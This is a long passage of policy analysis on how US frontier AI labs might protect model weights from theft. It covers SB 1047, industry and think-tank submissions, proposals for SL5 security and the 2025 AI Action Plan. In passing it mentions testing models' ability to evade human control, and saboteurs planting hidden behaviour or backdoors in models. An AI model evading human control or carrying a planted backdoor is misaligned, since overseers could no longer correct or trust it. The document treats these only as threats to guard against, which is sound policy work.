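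OpenAI wrote to OSTP again on 27 October. Most of the letter was about electricity, and in it Lehane (2025) called for 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year. The last section returned to national security. OpenAI now wanted CAISI to be the "front door", with enough staff and technical resources. It also asked that companies working with CAISI be exempt from state laws on frontier model "security and safety", a wider exemption than the one it had sought in March. The section did not repeat the request for classified intelligence about Chinese espionage.

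In a new request, OpenAI asked for sensitive technical data that companies gave CAISI to be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. Without an exemption, labs have good reason not to tell the agency about their weaknesses, because it might have to release that information.

OpenAI had also begun to describe a federal rule it could accept, one that would set objectives without prescribing designs, rely on accredited assessors, protect companies that followed recognised standards, and expire unless renewed. But it also said that regulation should not outpace standards agreed by experts, and it called those for frontier models "still nascent". On those terms, a federal mandate could be a long way off. In the meantime, OpenAI wanted the Defense Department to merge its overlapping cybersecurity rules and accept reviews that other agencies had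 already done.

The most ambitious idea in OpenAI's proposal was "Classified Stargate". Stargate is OpenAI's programme of giant data centres, for which it had planned $500 billion of investment. In the classified version, private investors and government partners would build accredited data centres solely for government AI. OpenAI argued that a growing shortage of AI chips on classified networks was holding back defence and intelligence work.

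Such buildings could give a model some of the strongest protection available, because they would have to meet the government's own rules for classified information. But they would protect only the copies inside them. The proposal would make government use of AI safer without doing much to secure OpenAI itself, which would still train its models and serve ordinary customers elsewhere. State attackers could look there for a less secure copy, an approach RAND had given its highest feasibility score for such attackers.

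### Company positions in 2026

Google's position changed the most. In March 2025 it had complained that policymakers gave "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a frontier AI regulatory organisation. This industry-funded body would write and enforce binding rules, and a federal agency would supervise it and hold a final veto. Google's models for it included the organisation that sets reliability rules for the electricity grid and the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Google said recent advances in AI's cybersecurity and biology capabilities had shown the need for safeguards.

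Any company that developed a frontier model would become a member. The threshold would initially be 10²⁶ training operations, until experts had devised a test based on a model's abilities. Each member would have to publish and follow a safety framework that included its practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised copying or tampering. Independent auditors would check compliance every year, and the company would have to confirm that it had followed its framework before releasing a significantly new model. Staff at the new body could hold security clearances and would earn market salaries, which CAISI, as a government office, would struggle to match.

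Google's proposal comes close to a mandate, but the early audits would only establish whether a lab had followed its own plan, so a lab with a weak plan could pass. Google expected audits against common standards to follow once the organisation had adopted some, but set no date. Industry representatives would share the organisation's board with independent directors, which would give companies a say in how demanding the standards become. To address its own earlier objection about disclosure, Google proposed that companies publish the outline of their security practices, while the audit reports would go confidentially to the regulator.

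Microsoft agreed in 2026 to let government experts test its models, as ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported, and to work with Britain's AI Security Institute on ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities and safeguards. In August, Microsoft (2026) published a letter arguing that a strong open ecosystem would matter more to American leadership than any one frontier model. The version in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* warned against premature restrictions on open models.

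Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a similar case that month. According to the radio station WDEZ, he argued that American developers of open models faced more restrictions on training data than foreign labs did, and that US policy had to ease those restrictions. The only new check he announced was to give Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models.

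Zuckerberg wanted policy on distillation rethought. The letter called distillation a legitimate and widely used technique that policymakers should not confuse with misappropriation, and treated "unlawful efforts to extract value" as a separate matter. For a lab that sells access to a closed model, a rival that copies the model's abilities through millions of queries may do nearly as much commercial harm as one that steals its weights. No company in this debate defends stealing weights, so government can help prevent theft without favouring any of them. Trying to protect labs from distillation as well would favour closed developers over open ones.

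## The free-market and accelerationist case against mandates

California's SB 1047 got further than any federal proposal to make lab security a legal duty. Both houses of the state legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Investors, free-market think tanks and accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, have since reused many of the arguments first made against it. OpenAI cited the bill in 2025 when asking for relief from state laws.

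### What SB 1047 required

The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, using computing power worth over $100 million. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required developers to put in place "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" before training began. These had to suit the model's risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats", a term for well-resourced attackers who get inside an organisation and stay there to steal or sabotage. That description fits the state agencies RAND had in mind for SL4 and SL5, but the bill named no security level and required only reasonable protections.

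If a theft of model weights demonstrably raised the risk of mass casualties or similar harm, the developer would have had 72 hours to report it to the state's attorney general. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. If a violation led to a theft, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold, the penalty for a first violation could have reached about $10 million.

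Besides security, the bill required developers to be able to shut a model down, to write and follow a safety protocol, and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Opponents mostly argued against these other duties.

### The campaign against the bill

The venture capital firm a16z (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024), which had investments in nearly a hundred AI companies, objected to the security duty itself. In a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, the firm listed the cybersecurity protections first among the complex obligations it called "expensive and burdensome", especially for start-ups. It argued that existing law already punished people who made biological weapons or launched large cyberattacks, so the bill would add cost and little protection.

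The firm's letter, dated 2 August, responded to an earlier draft, and the final text addressed several of its complaints. The firm had warned that the law would cover anyone who modified a large model, but the final version covered only those who spent more than $10 million retraining one. It also dropped the penalty of perjury from the statement that company officers had to sign, and limited the shutdown duty to models the developer still controlled. Start-up founders organised by the investor Y Combinator, who also opposed the bill, were less careful about the text. They claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software, which Lovely called flatly untrue in *Lies and deception*.

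Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, raised a more serious objection in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that the bill tied companies' liability to standards and tests that did not exist yet. This was a fair criticism of the rules on catastrophic harm, since nobody could reliably measure whether a model might cause it, but it was less fair to the security duty. RAND had published its list of defences in May, and companies had decades of experience protecting computer networks. The highest security levels were still out of reach, but a duty to take reasonable precautions would not have required them.

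OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that national security belonged to the federal government, which had the expertise, and that states would compete with it for scarce specialists. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also said it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings and was not based on evidence about how AI was developing, but he did not mention its security duty.

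His objections are weak against that duty. A small model may well be dangerous to release, but the cost of training a model is a reasonable guide to how much a thief would save by stealing it. Considering where the developer uses the model doesn't help either, because a thief will use it differently. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected to regulating uses instead of development, arguing that once an unsafe system exists, nobody can enforce rules about what people do with it. That argument plainly holds for a stolen copy in a foreign intelligence service's data centre.

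Newsom did not endorse the free-market case. He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted", and thought a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter bill by Wiener. It too treats some thefts of model weights as critical safety incidents, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

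### The submissions of March 2025

a16z broadened its objection to one bill into a general principle when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) summarised the firm's submission in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* and asked government to "regulate harms, not AI model development". They wrote that no law dictates how to build a computer, but the law does forbid using one to hurt people. They wanted AI treated the same way, with prosecutors enforcing existing law and legislators filling any gaps. They did not discuss how labs should protect their models, but a legal duty to secure a training cluster would regulate development and so violate their principle.

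The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, took security more seriously. Its cybersecurity team distinguished AI "safety", which it thought people had often used to justify excessive caution, from AI security, which it considered essential to American leadership. The R Street Institute (2025) still wanted nearly all government help to be voluntary. CISA would write guidelines and work with other agencies on a separate framework for each industry that used AI, and none of these were to become "compliance exercises". For open-source AI, it asked for a cybersecurity checklist instead of licensing or certification.

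In the same submission, R Street called for a federal privacy law with binding data-security requirements. It reasoned that many companies holding sensitive personal data probably protected it badly, and that China wanted to steal it. Both points apply at least as well to model weights. R Street did not explain why a company should be legally required to protect its customers' records but not a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

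Alliance for the Future, an accelerationist advocacy group, wanted "permissionless innovation". It argued that societies which hold back technology end up at the mercy of those that do not, as Japan did when American warships arrived in 1853 after two and a half centuries of isolation. Its *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) opposed broad compliance regimes and dismissed much AI safety research as "rigged experiments". The group's case against regulation did not address theft, but its belief that American safety depended on keeping a technological edge is a strong reason to stop rivals from copying the technology.

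Libertarian think tanks said even less about labs. Reason Foundation's *Best practices for development of a federal artificial intelligence action plan* warned that governments that regulate a technology early can unknowingly cut off whole lines of development. The Cato Institute's *Comments of Matt Mittelsteadt in response to Request for Information* (2025) discussed only tariffs and federal efforts to remove political bias from AI. In a July reaction to the finished plan, also published by Cato, Mittelsteadt welcomed its greater emphasis on cybersecurity.

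| Source | What it opposes | Position on a duty to secure labs |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | SB 1047, including its cybersecurity clause | Opposes it expressly |
| House Science Committee Democrats, 2024 | Liability based on standards that do not exist yet | Opposes it as part of the bill |
| OpenAI, 2024 | State regulation of frontier models | Opposes it at state level |
| R Street Institute, 2025 | Licensing, certification and "compliance exercises" | Prefers voluntary guidance |
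| Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025 | Regulation of model development | Opposes it by implication |
| Alliance for the Future, 2025 | Licences and broad compliance regimes | Opposes it by implication |
| Reason Foundation, 2025 | Early regulation of AI | Opposes it by implication |
| Mittelsteadt, 2025 | Tariffs and federal rules on political bias | None stated |

Only a16z's 2024 letter explicitly opposes a security duty for labs. Inclusion in the table does not mean that the others considered such a duty and rejected it.

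### Punishing harm after the fact

Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, defended the firm's principle in *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose parent network a16z had recently bought. He said he did not oppose all regulation, and he wanted government to provide the staff, money and technical skill needed to build cases against people who misuse AI. He called development itself "just science" and argued that rules that slowed it would do little to prevent harm.

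The host, Nathan Labenz, replied that some harms are so large and permanent that punishment comes too late. If the Covid pandemic began in a laboratory, he said, fining the laboratory would hardly help. Perault answered that even after the pandemic, governments had left scientists free to study dangerous viruses because the research helps to fight them.

His comparison supports a security duty. Labenz had already pointed out that nobody tells biologists which experiments to run, but society does expect them to work at a suitable level of security. A rule on storing model weights leaves a lab free to train whatever it likes, just as a rule on storing a virus leaves researchers free to study it.

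Punishing wrongdoers also works unusually badly against theft by a foreign state. Such theft is already a crime, but American prosecutors can rarely reach the people who commit it, so the threat of prosecution deters them less than it deters domestic criminals. Prosecutors can charge an employee who copies files, as they did in the Google case, but by then the files may be abroad.

### Compliance costs and large firms

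a16z's most frequent argument is that regulation protects large companies from small ones. A big technology firm has what a16z called "armies of lawyers", while a start-up has to hire outside counsel or do without. Perault was especially worried by proposals that would cover only five or ten companies, a limit that supporters regard as a concession. He thought it meant that legislators had accepted, and might even help to create, a market in which only a few firms could work at the frontier.

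According to a16z, the usual reply that a high threshold exempts small firms is only partly reassuring, because several start-ups it had funded had each raised well over $100 million to train models. Such companies have few staff and little revenue but spend heavily on computing power, and one of them could plausibly have crossed SB 1047's threshold.

A better reply is that the cost depends on the measure. A company that can spend $100 million on a training run can afford two-party control and a short list of people with access to the weights. But much of the cost of isolated data centres and guards is the same however many customers a lab has, so a mandate set at SL5 could leave the frontier to the richest firms. The argument is therefore weak against a basic duty but strong against an extreme one, unless government pays part of the cost. The argument is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's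 opposition to SB 1047, since OpenAI ought to have gained from rules that kept out its smaller rivals.

### Whether companies already have reason enough

A frontier model is an asset worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so a lab's owners should want to protect it without being told to. Investors have the same interest. a16z noted in a later policy statement, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, that its funds last 10 to 20 years and that a boom in insecure products would be "a failure, not a triumph". A company also knows its own systems better than an inspector and can change its defences as soon as an attacker changes methods, whereas a regulator may take years to revise a rule.

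This incentive is real, but it covers only the company's own losses. If a government steals a model and uses it to plan cyberattacks, the victims of those attacks suffer most of the harm. The lab might lose no customers, because an intelligence service doesn't need to sell the model or even reveal that it has it. So a lab acting in its own interest will spend less on security than the public would want. The labs' record supports this, since in 2024 they had not finished even the measures that RAND considered urgent. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, welcomed the Action Plan's attention to security at frontier labs because, in its view, the labs were not equipped to protect their weights or algorithmic secrets.

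Paying for defences or passing on intelligence would also narrow the gap between private and public interests, without a mandate. The argument from self-interest therefore fails mainly as a reason for government to do nothing, and its failure does not settle what government should do.

### Secrecy and the pace of research

Lofgren reminded Wiener that most of the discoveries behind modern AI had come from open science. Her example was the transformer, the attention-based network design that Google researchers published in 2017. If Google had kept it secret, the American companies that later built on it would have started much further back. Restricting information within a lab can do similar damage on a smaller scale, because researchers can't improve on findings they aren't allowed to see.

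Mittelsteadt's submission contains another reason to doubt the value of secrecy, although he used it to argue against rules on political bias. xAI and Anthropic released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1. OpenAI matched Google's Deep Research, a tool that compiles reports from the web, in six weeks. If competitors can catch up that fast by watching what a company sells, hiding the details may not delay them for long.

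But these rivals already had first-rate researchers and plenty of chips, and they learned of the products only on release, much later than a spy inside the lab would have. The open-science argument also concerns ideas, whereas SB 1047's security clause protected models. A lab can secure its weights and still publish every method it used to train them. The leading companies also often keep those methods secret for commercial reasons, without any law requiring it. The harm to research is therefore a strong objection to making labs compartmentalize algorithmic secrets, but a very weak one to making them guard weights.

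### Trusting government with secrets

Under a mandate, officials also learn how labs defend themselves. In 2024 a16z complained that the draft of SB 1047 contained no protections for the confidential information in companies' filings, so a competitor or criminal could obtain it with a simple public-records request. The firm also compared the required shutdown mechanism to a backdoor in encryption, warning that if officials could have a model switched off, a hacker might find a way to do it too.

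The final bill exempted safety protocols and audit reports sent to the attorney general from the public-records law. It also let companies redact trade secrets and anything that could endanger the public, although the attorney general could still request the full versions. These provisions address the complaint about record requests but do not protect the documents from hackers. Foreign spies have already stolen security clearance files from the US government, and a collection of every lab's weaknesses would be an equally attractive target.

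The sensible response to the risk of government leaks is to limit what government holds. An inspector can examine a lab's defences on site and take away only a pass or a fail. A mandate doesn't require the state to keep a copy of the weights, or even a detailed map of the network that stores them. Voluntary partnership also creates a risk of leaks, and the risk may be greater because joint red-teaming produces a list of weaknesses that a spy would want. The objection that government leaks therefore applies equally to the help that R Street and several labs requested.

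### From security rules to licences

Accelerationists worry most about what a modest rule might become. Alliance for the Future blamed "rigid, fear-driven regulation" for nearly halting American nuclear plant construction for half a century. In this view, a duty to have reasonable security leads to an official definition of "reasonable", then to inspections, and finally to a requirement to get approval before training any model.

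SB 1047 required no licence, and each developer would have written its own safety protocol. But anyone who feared that the law would become stricter could point to clauses that allowed it. From 2027 a state agency would have revised the computing thresholds every year and issued more specific guidance on developers' duties, subject to the approval of a new nine-member board. The attorney general could also have asked a court to stop a company from breaking the rules.

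Legislators could reduce this risk by passing a statute that covers only the protection of weights and gives no agency any say over training or release. SB 1047 and the Senate bill of December 2024 did the opposite. Later events also weakened the idea that refusing a security mandate prevents licensing. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control powers to make Anthropic apply for a licence, even though no federal law set security standards for frontier labs. An accelerationist could reply that the episode shows how readily officials turn a security concern into a licensing requirement. Even so, a statute that clearly defined adequate security might give officials less reason to improvise.

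### What a16z came to accept

a16z's later roadmap for federal legislation gave government a larger role. One of its nine parts concerns catastrophic cyber and national security risks. As one option, a16z suggested that a federal technical office identify and test what models can do in areas such as biological and nuclear attacks, along with their "ability to evade human control". Alliance for the Future had called the danger of models evading human control speculation without evidence. a16z also wanted an antitrust exception so that AI companies could warn one another about criminals misusing their models, and it accepted a federal rule that developers publish a few basic facts about each model.

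The roadmap asks government to learn what models can do but proposes no duty to protect them. a16z did recognise that weights are worth keeping secret, writing that disclosure rules should never force a company to reveal them. The firm justified its relaxed view of cyber risk by saying that AI helps attackers and defenders alike. That may hold for a model that both sides can buy, but not for a stolen one, because the thief can remove its safeguards while paying customers still have to work within them.

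In April 2026 the firm returned to SB 1047, this time objecting that the bill's "administrative, technical, and physical" protections would have burdened open-source developers most, because they have little control over what others do with their models. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, warned of "bans in disguise", meaning rules that leave open development legal but make compliance impossible. They wrote that 80 per cent of developers who build with open-source tools were using Chinese ones, and feared that every new burden would push more developers to do the same.

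They had a point about the bill as a whole, which also required developers to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that they could trace a model's actions back to that model. The point is weaker for the security clause, which in the final text covered the developer's own model and the copies the developer still controlled. A company that published its weights would not have had to guard the copies other people downloaded.

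### Open weights and the industry letter

Some opponents of mandates think guarding weights is a mistake in itself. The open-weights letter that Nvidia and Microsoft published in August 2026, dated 24 July, makes the fullest case for openness. More than two hundred companies and organisations signed it, including a16z, Meta, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

The signatories conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or withdraw. They argued that closed models are not automatically safer, since they "can be breached, misused, or fail" without outsiders noticing. They also argued that if everyone relies on a handful of closed models, the failure of any one would affect everyone. Because attackers already use advanced AI, the signatories said, defenders need models of similar ability that they can inspect and run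 themselves. The signatories expected outside researchers to find and fix flaws in open models, as programmers have long done with open-source software.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) disputes the comparison with software, writing in 2025 that the two kinds of openness were "fundamentally different". Programmers can read source code line by line and send every user a correction, but nobody can read a model's weights that way, and the developer cannot make users replace a copy that turns out to be dangerous.

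Even if the signatories are right about openness, their case does little to show that guarding closed weights is pointless. The possibility of a breach is a reason to protect a closed model better. Theft also does not spread a model's benefits, because a foreign intelligence service that steals one will not share it with the hospitals and small businesses that need better defences. OpenAI and Google, which signed the letter, also sell access to closed models and have good reason to keep those weights private.

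The claim that guarding weights is harmful is stronger when a security rule would stop a company from publishing them. A mandate could allow publication by applying only until the developer decides to release the model. Open-weight developers might want such a rule, because a saboteur who planted a hidden behaviour in a model shortly before its release would affect everyone who downloaded it.

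## What policy institutes asked for in 2025 and what the AI Action Plan took up

Free-market groups wanted the AI Action Plan to impose as little as possible on developers. Six policy institutes answered the same request for comments in March 2025 by asking government to take a much larger part in protecting labs. They were the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Institute for Progress (IFP), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for AI Policy (CAIP). None of the six had a model to sell, so they lacked the commercial motives that complicate the developers' letters. They disagreed mainly about how much pressure government should put on a lab that declined its help.

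### Research money and standards

The mildest request, from the Washington innovation-policy think tank IFP (2025), was for research money. IFP argued that private firms were spending trillions of dollars on AI but cared more about commercial uses than security. It listed hardware problems that public money could help solve. Nvidia's newest chips supported confidential computing across a server rack, but not yet robustly enough across a whole cluster. Leading chips were also vulnerable to physical attack and leaked information through electromagnetic emissions that an attacker could read. IFP wanted DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, or a related programme to offer a prize for tamper-resistant enclosures that would not slow the chips down much.

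IFP also wanted public funding for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software has no bugs. Verifying the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, had taken five years, and IFP expected AI to make such work much faster. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) called for new centres on AI security and reliability at the Energy Department's national laboratories, and for OSTP to include critical AI security technologies in the government's annual research priorities. Such research is easy to support because it places no requirements on labs, but this also means labs can ignore the results.

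Institutes also asked for security standards, which come closer to prescribing what labs do. IAPS asked that NIST write standards equivalent to RAND's SL4 and SL5 for protecting weights, and further standards for algorithms and training data. RAND had not offered its levels as a standard. CNAS (2024) had asked the previous November for data centre security standards "proportionate to emerging risks". In March, CNAS's reply to the White House, *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues, 2025), proposed working with companies to "uplift security requirements for AI labs and datacenters". Such requirements could range from contract terms to a legal duty.

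IFP thought government could start with existing standards, including the Defense Department's highest cybersecurity tier for contractors and the strictest federal tier for cloud services. It conceded that these would not stop the most sophisticated attackers, so officials would also have to help builders directly with design, staff screening and penetration tests. IFP wanted the Defense Department to build and run a pilot cluster at SL4 to learn what worked. It wrote that no AI training data centre had reached that level, but thought one probably could within a few years.

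### Intelligence and cleared staff

IAPS argued that even the richest companies might already be unable to counter foreign espionage alone, because only governments have the necessary legal powers and intelligence. It proposed a pilot scheme for exchanging threat information with AI developers, modelled on programmes that the Energy Department and CISA run for other industries. It also wanted developers to receive classified briefings, and intelligence agencies to prioritise finding out which states were targeting the industry.

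Both IAPS and CAIP wanted the government to treat AI as critical infrastructure, but for different purposes. IAPS wanted the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), as lead agency, to provide technical assistance to a new sector of AI developers, cloud companies and chipmakers. CAIP said in its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) that the purpose was to gather data on cyber incidents, which suggests a reporting duty.

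ARI (2025) proposed that the NSA, FBI and CISA share their tools and expertise with labs, arguing that labs' existing defences were "woefully inadequate". Its evidence was a letter from two former OpenAI employees, who had first-hand knowledge of a frontier lab, but only of one, and no longer worked there.

The institutes wrote less about security clearances than Anthropic and OpenAI did, although a lab without cleared staff can make little use of classified briefings. One reason may be that clearances conflict with the institutes' desire for more foreign researchers. IFP noted that most researchers in the United States with doctorates in AI were born abroad, and it devoted a section to easing their visas. IST's *Setting the Foundation of a New National Strategy on AI* (2025) called for quick visas and a path to citizenship for the best minds in AI, and for tighter management of student numbers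 from countries whose intelligence services might recruit them, but neither measure would help a lab decide which of its current employees to trust.

### Conditions and mandates

IFP proposed "Special Compute Zones", regions where the government would speed up permits for AI clusters of at least five gigawatts, help finance power plants, and give builders priority for scarce equipment such as gas turbines. In return, companies would have to commit to security measures that protect against foreign states.

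IFP reasoned that a lab would fall behind its rivals if it alone paid for such protection, and that cheap land and early access to power could make up for the cost. Offering these in exchange for security would also impose the requirements before construction, which is the best time to do so. But the arrangement would not cover existing clusters or companies that found their own sites and electricity.

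ARI proposed that intelligence agencies regularly test labs' defences by attacking them. Labs could refuse, but would then become ineligible for defence contracts and other sensitive government work. Any lab that leased a federal site would have to take part. Anthropic had asked for contract terms covering the systems that serve the government. ARI's condition appears to go further, because the agencies would test the lab as well as the product it sold, and so might find weaknesses in the training cluster.

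Only CAIP made a mandate its main request. CAIP (2025) proposed mandatory independent audits to examine advanced AI for national security threats and verify its security, and called these audits the administration's top priority in AI policy. Auditors need a standard to audit against, so the proposal would have worked best together with the SL4 and SL5 standards that IAPS wanted, which did not yet exist.

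### The option of SL5

In its reply, IST instead asked the government to help labs prepare for SL5, the highest level of protection, while leaving each lab to decide whether to adopt it. IST's SL5 Task Force was already working to enable labs to reach SL5 within one to three months of choosing to. IST thought labs might need SL5 within a year or two, once AI could automate AI research, because even small acts of hidden sabotage could then compound into a large setback.

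Nevo, who had led RAND's 2024 study of the theft of model weights, developed this idea into a proposal for a five-part national programme in an essay for IFP's collection The Launch Sequence. The White House's National Security Council and OSTP would coordinate the programme over two to three years.

| Part | Main measures | Agencies with a leading role |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit labs' code, replace insecure components, prove important parts correct | NSA, CISA, DARPA |
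| Hardware | Share government anti-tamper technology, develop more secure components, trace supply chains | DARPA, National Science Foundation, BIS |
| Personnel | Screen staff, control access to weights and secrets, protect threatened employees | CISA, Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, CAISI |
| Facilities | Study feasibility, build small pilots, then build full SL5 data centres | CAISI, Defense and Energy Departments |
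| Support across all assets | Attack exercises every quarter, threat intelligence, faster clearances | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA |

Government would pay for most of the research. The full data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and the essay leaves open how taxpayers and companies would split the cost. Government would own the centres and run them through partnerships with companies, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. The pilots would come first and would run finished models but not train new ones from scratch. They could also be used in an emergency to protect a model whose importance became clear only after training.

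Nevo thought companies would not do this without help, partly because of the competitive pressure that IFP had described to the White House. Much of the harm would also fall on others. For instance, a backdoor that a foreign state plants for use in wartime does not reduce the company's peacetime profits.

Nevo cited the labs' published commitments as evidence. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security, enough to stop opportunistic hackers, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had promised no specific security measures even for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely.

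The sprint would not require any company to adopt SL5. Nevo argued that if national security depended on protecting AI tomorrow, the country would still be years away from being able to protect it. Developing the tools now would not in itself slow anyone's research. Officials could decide later, when they knew more about what the models could do, whether to require SL5, reward it or leave the choice to the companies.

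This makes the sprint easy to support, since even an official who doubts that AI will ever decide a war can want the tools ready. But the tools only help if labs use them in time, and the essay gives no test for when to start. A lab that waits for proof that its model is dangerous may strengthen its security only after the weights have been stolen. If Nevo is right about competition, few labs would choose SL5 voluntarily even once the tools existed. Unless government paid most of the cost or the labs adopted it together, someone would eventually have to require it.

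To address this problem, IST asked for a limited exemption from antitrust law so that labs could cooperate on security and share the benefits. The sprint also includes a measure that is hard to call optional, under which the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems every quarter and require rapid repair of critical weaknesses. The agencies would use software flaws unknown to the software's makers, physical intrusion and insiders' passwords.

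Gladstone AI, which had proposed licences for developers in 2024, published a report in April 2025 on securing a national superintelligence project. A rival state would target such a project with its greatest effort from the start, so the protection Nevo described would have to be in place before the project began.

### CSET's cheaper proposals

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, focused on measures that agencies could take quickly under existing powers. It wanted labs and intelligence agencies to share information with each other, because labs see attacks that the agencies miss. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, were already monitoring attackers together. Where intelligence was too sensitive to share, agencies could still pass on lessons from running secure facilities.

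CSET suggested building on two existing bodies: CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which had already run exercises simulating AI incidents, and the Frontier Model Forum, which could act as a single point of contact for its member companies. The more ambitious alternative was a dedicated information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI, which a group of senators had suggested in 2024. The Forum would be quicker to use, but it would leave out any frontier lab that was not a member.

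Like RAND and Nevo, CSET expected that securing a model in public use against foreign states could take years. It therefore wanted the NSA and CAISI to start exploring options, and government research agencies to fund secure ways of connecting users to a model. Labs could then adopt the published designs instead of each inventing its own.

### The text of the Action Plan

The White House published the final AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Its introduction, reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), includes a promise to prevent malicious actors from misusing or stealing American technology. Three later passages, as they appear in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), contain recommendations for doing so.

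Of the three passages, only the one on protecting AI innovations addresses labs' own security. Its single recommendation is that the Defense Department, DHS, CAISI and intelligence agencies collaborate with the country's top developers and "enable the private sector to actively protect AI innovations" against threats such as hackers and disloyal insiders. Companies would therefore protect themselves with government help. Because so many agencies share the lead, it is unclear which one a lab should contact first. IAPS welcomed the passage but wanted the government to define the roles of CISA and the NSA, which the passage does not name.

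The plan recommends that DHS establish an "AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center", or AI-ISAC, working with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The recommendation appears in a section on critical infrastructure, and the centre would share information about AI security threats "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". Banks and utilities have similar centres for their own industries, but this one would serve critical infrastructure generally, including hospitals that use AI. AI labs might join or supply information, but the recommendation doesn't mention them. IAPS had asked the administration to make AI a critical infrastructure sector of its own, which it had not done.

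The third passage calls on the Defense Department, intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI, to "create new technical standards for high-security AI data centers". The data centers would serve the military and intelligence agencies and would have to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to RAND's description of SL5. The passage also encourages agencies to adopt classified computing for AI.

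The three passages use mild verbs for what agencies are to do (collaborate, enable, promote, create and advance), and none includes a deadline or a sum of money. McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025) describes the plan's goals as nonbinding.

The plan is firmer on other subjects. It calls for a mandate that federal agencies give their staff access to advanced language models where these would help. It also calls for purchasing guidelines that would limit government to buying language models from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". The administration was willing, then, to use federal contracts to influence how labs build their models. IFP, ARI and Anthropic had all suggested using federal contracts or other federal benefits to improve labs' security, but the plan's three security passages include no such condition.

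### The plan beside the requests

The table compares the plan's recommendations with requests the White House had received, or could have read, before July 2025. It leaves out the SL5 sprint and CSET's proposals, which may have appeared after the plan. Both use the name CAISI, which dates from mid-2025, so they came after the March deadline.

| Recommendation in the plan | Agencies named | Similar earlier requests | Main difference |
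|---|---|---|---|
| Help developers protect AI from hackers and insiders | Defense, DHS, CAISI, intelligence agencies | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and IAPS on threat information; ARI on tools and testing | The requests named particular services |
| Set up an AI-ISAC | DHS, CAISI, National Cyber Director | Anthropic; IAPS | The requests were for channels to labs |
| Write standards for high-security data centres | Defense, intelligence agencies, National Security Council, NIST | CNAS in 2024; Anthropic; IAPS | The plan's standards are for military and intelligence use |
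| Adopt classified computing for AI | None | IFP on a pilot cluster; OpenAI on faster clearances for classified work | The plan names no security level and no pilot |
| Collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI | Intelligence agencies, Energy, CAISI, National Security Council, OSTP | Anthropic; IAPS | Very little |
| Keep adversaries' technology out of AI infrastructure | None | IAPS on supply chains; OpenAI on data centres abroad | The plan covers sites in the United States |

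The AI Action Plan most closely matches the institutes' proposals on foreign AI projects, but this is the match that does least for lab security. Knowing what Chinese developers can build helps officials judge the American lead, but a lab's security team needs to know who is attacking the lab and how.

The plan usually addressed the subject of the other recommendations but left out what made them demanding. IAPS had asked for standards at two defined levels that any lab could use, while the plan offers standards for buildings that few labs will use. Two days after the plan was published, IST objected that private labs "also need such protections". Standards written for intelligence agencies could still spread to other labs. NIST later based a draft on this recommendation, and *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the draft as covering infrastructure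 for training models in general.

### What the plan left out

The three passages omit several of the institutes' main ideas: mandatory audits, regular attack tests by intelligence agencies, faster clearances for lab staff and an antitrust exemption for security work. Nor do they commit the government to paying for any part of a lab's defences.

The bargain IFP and ARI proposed over federal land is harder to trace in the plan. IST wrote that companies building on federal land would have to meet baseline security requirements, but in AGORA's copy of the plan, the recommendation on federal land is only for agencies to identify suitable sites. A separate recommendation is to keep adversaries' equipment out of the infrastructure, a much narrower condition than protection against foreign states.

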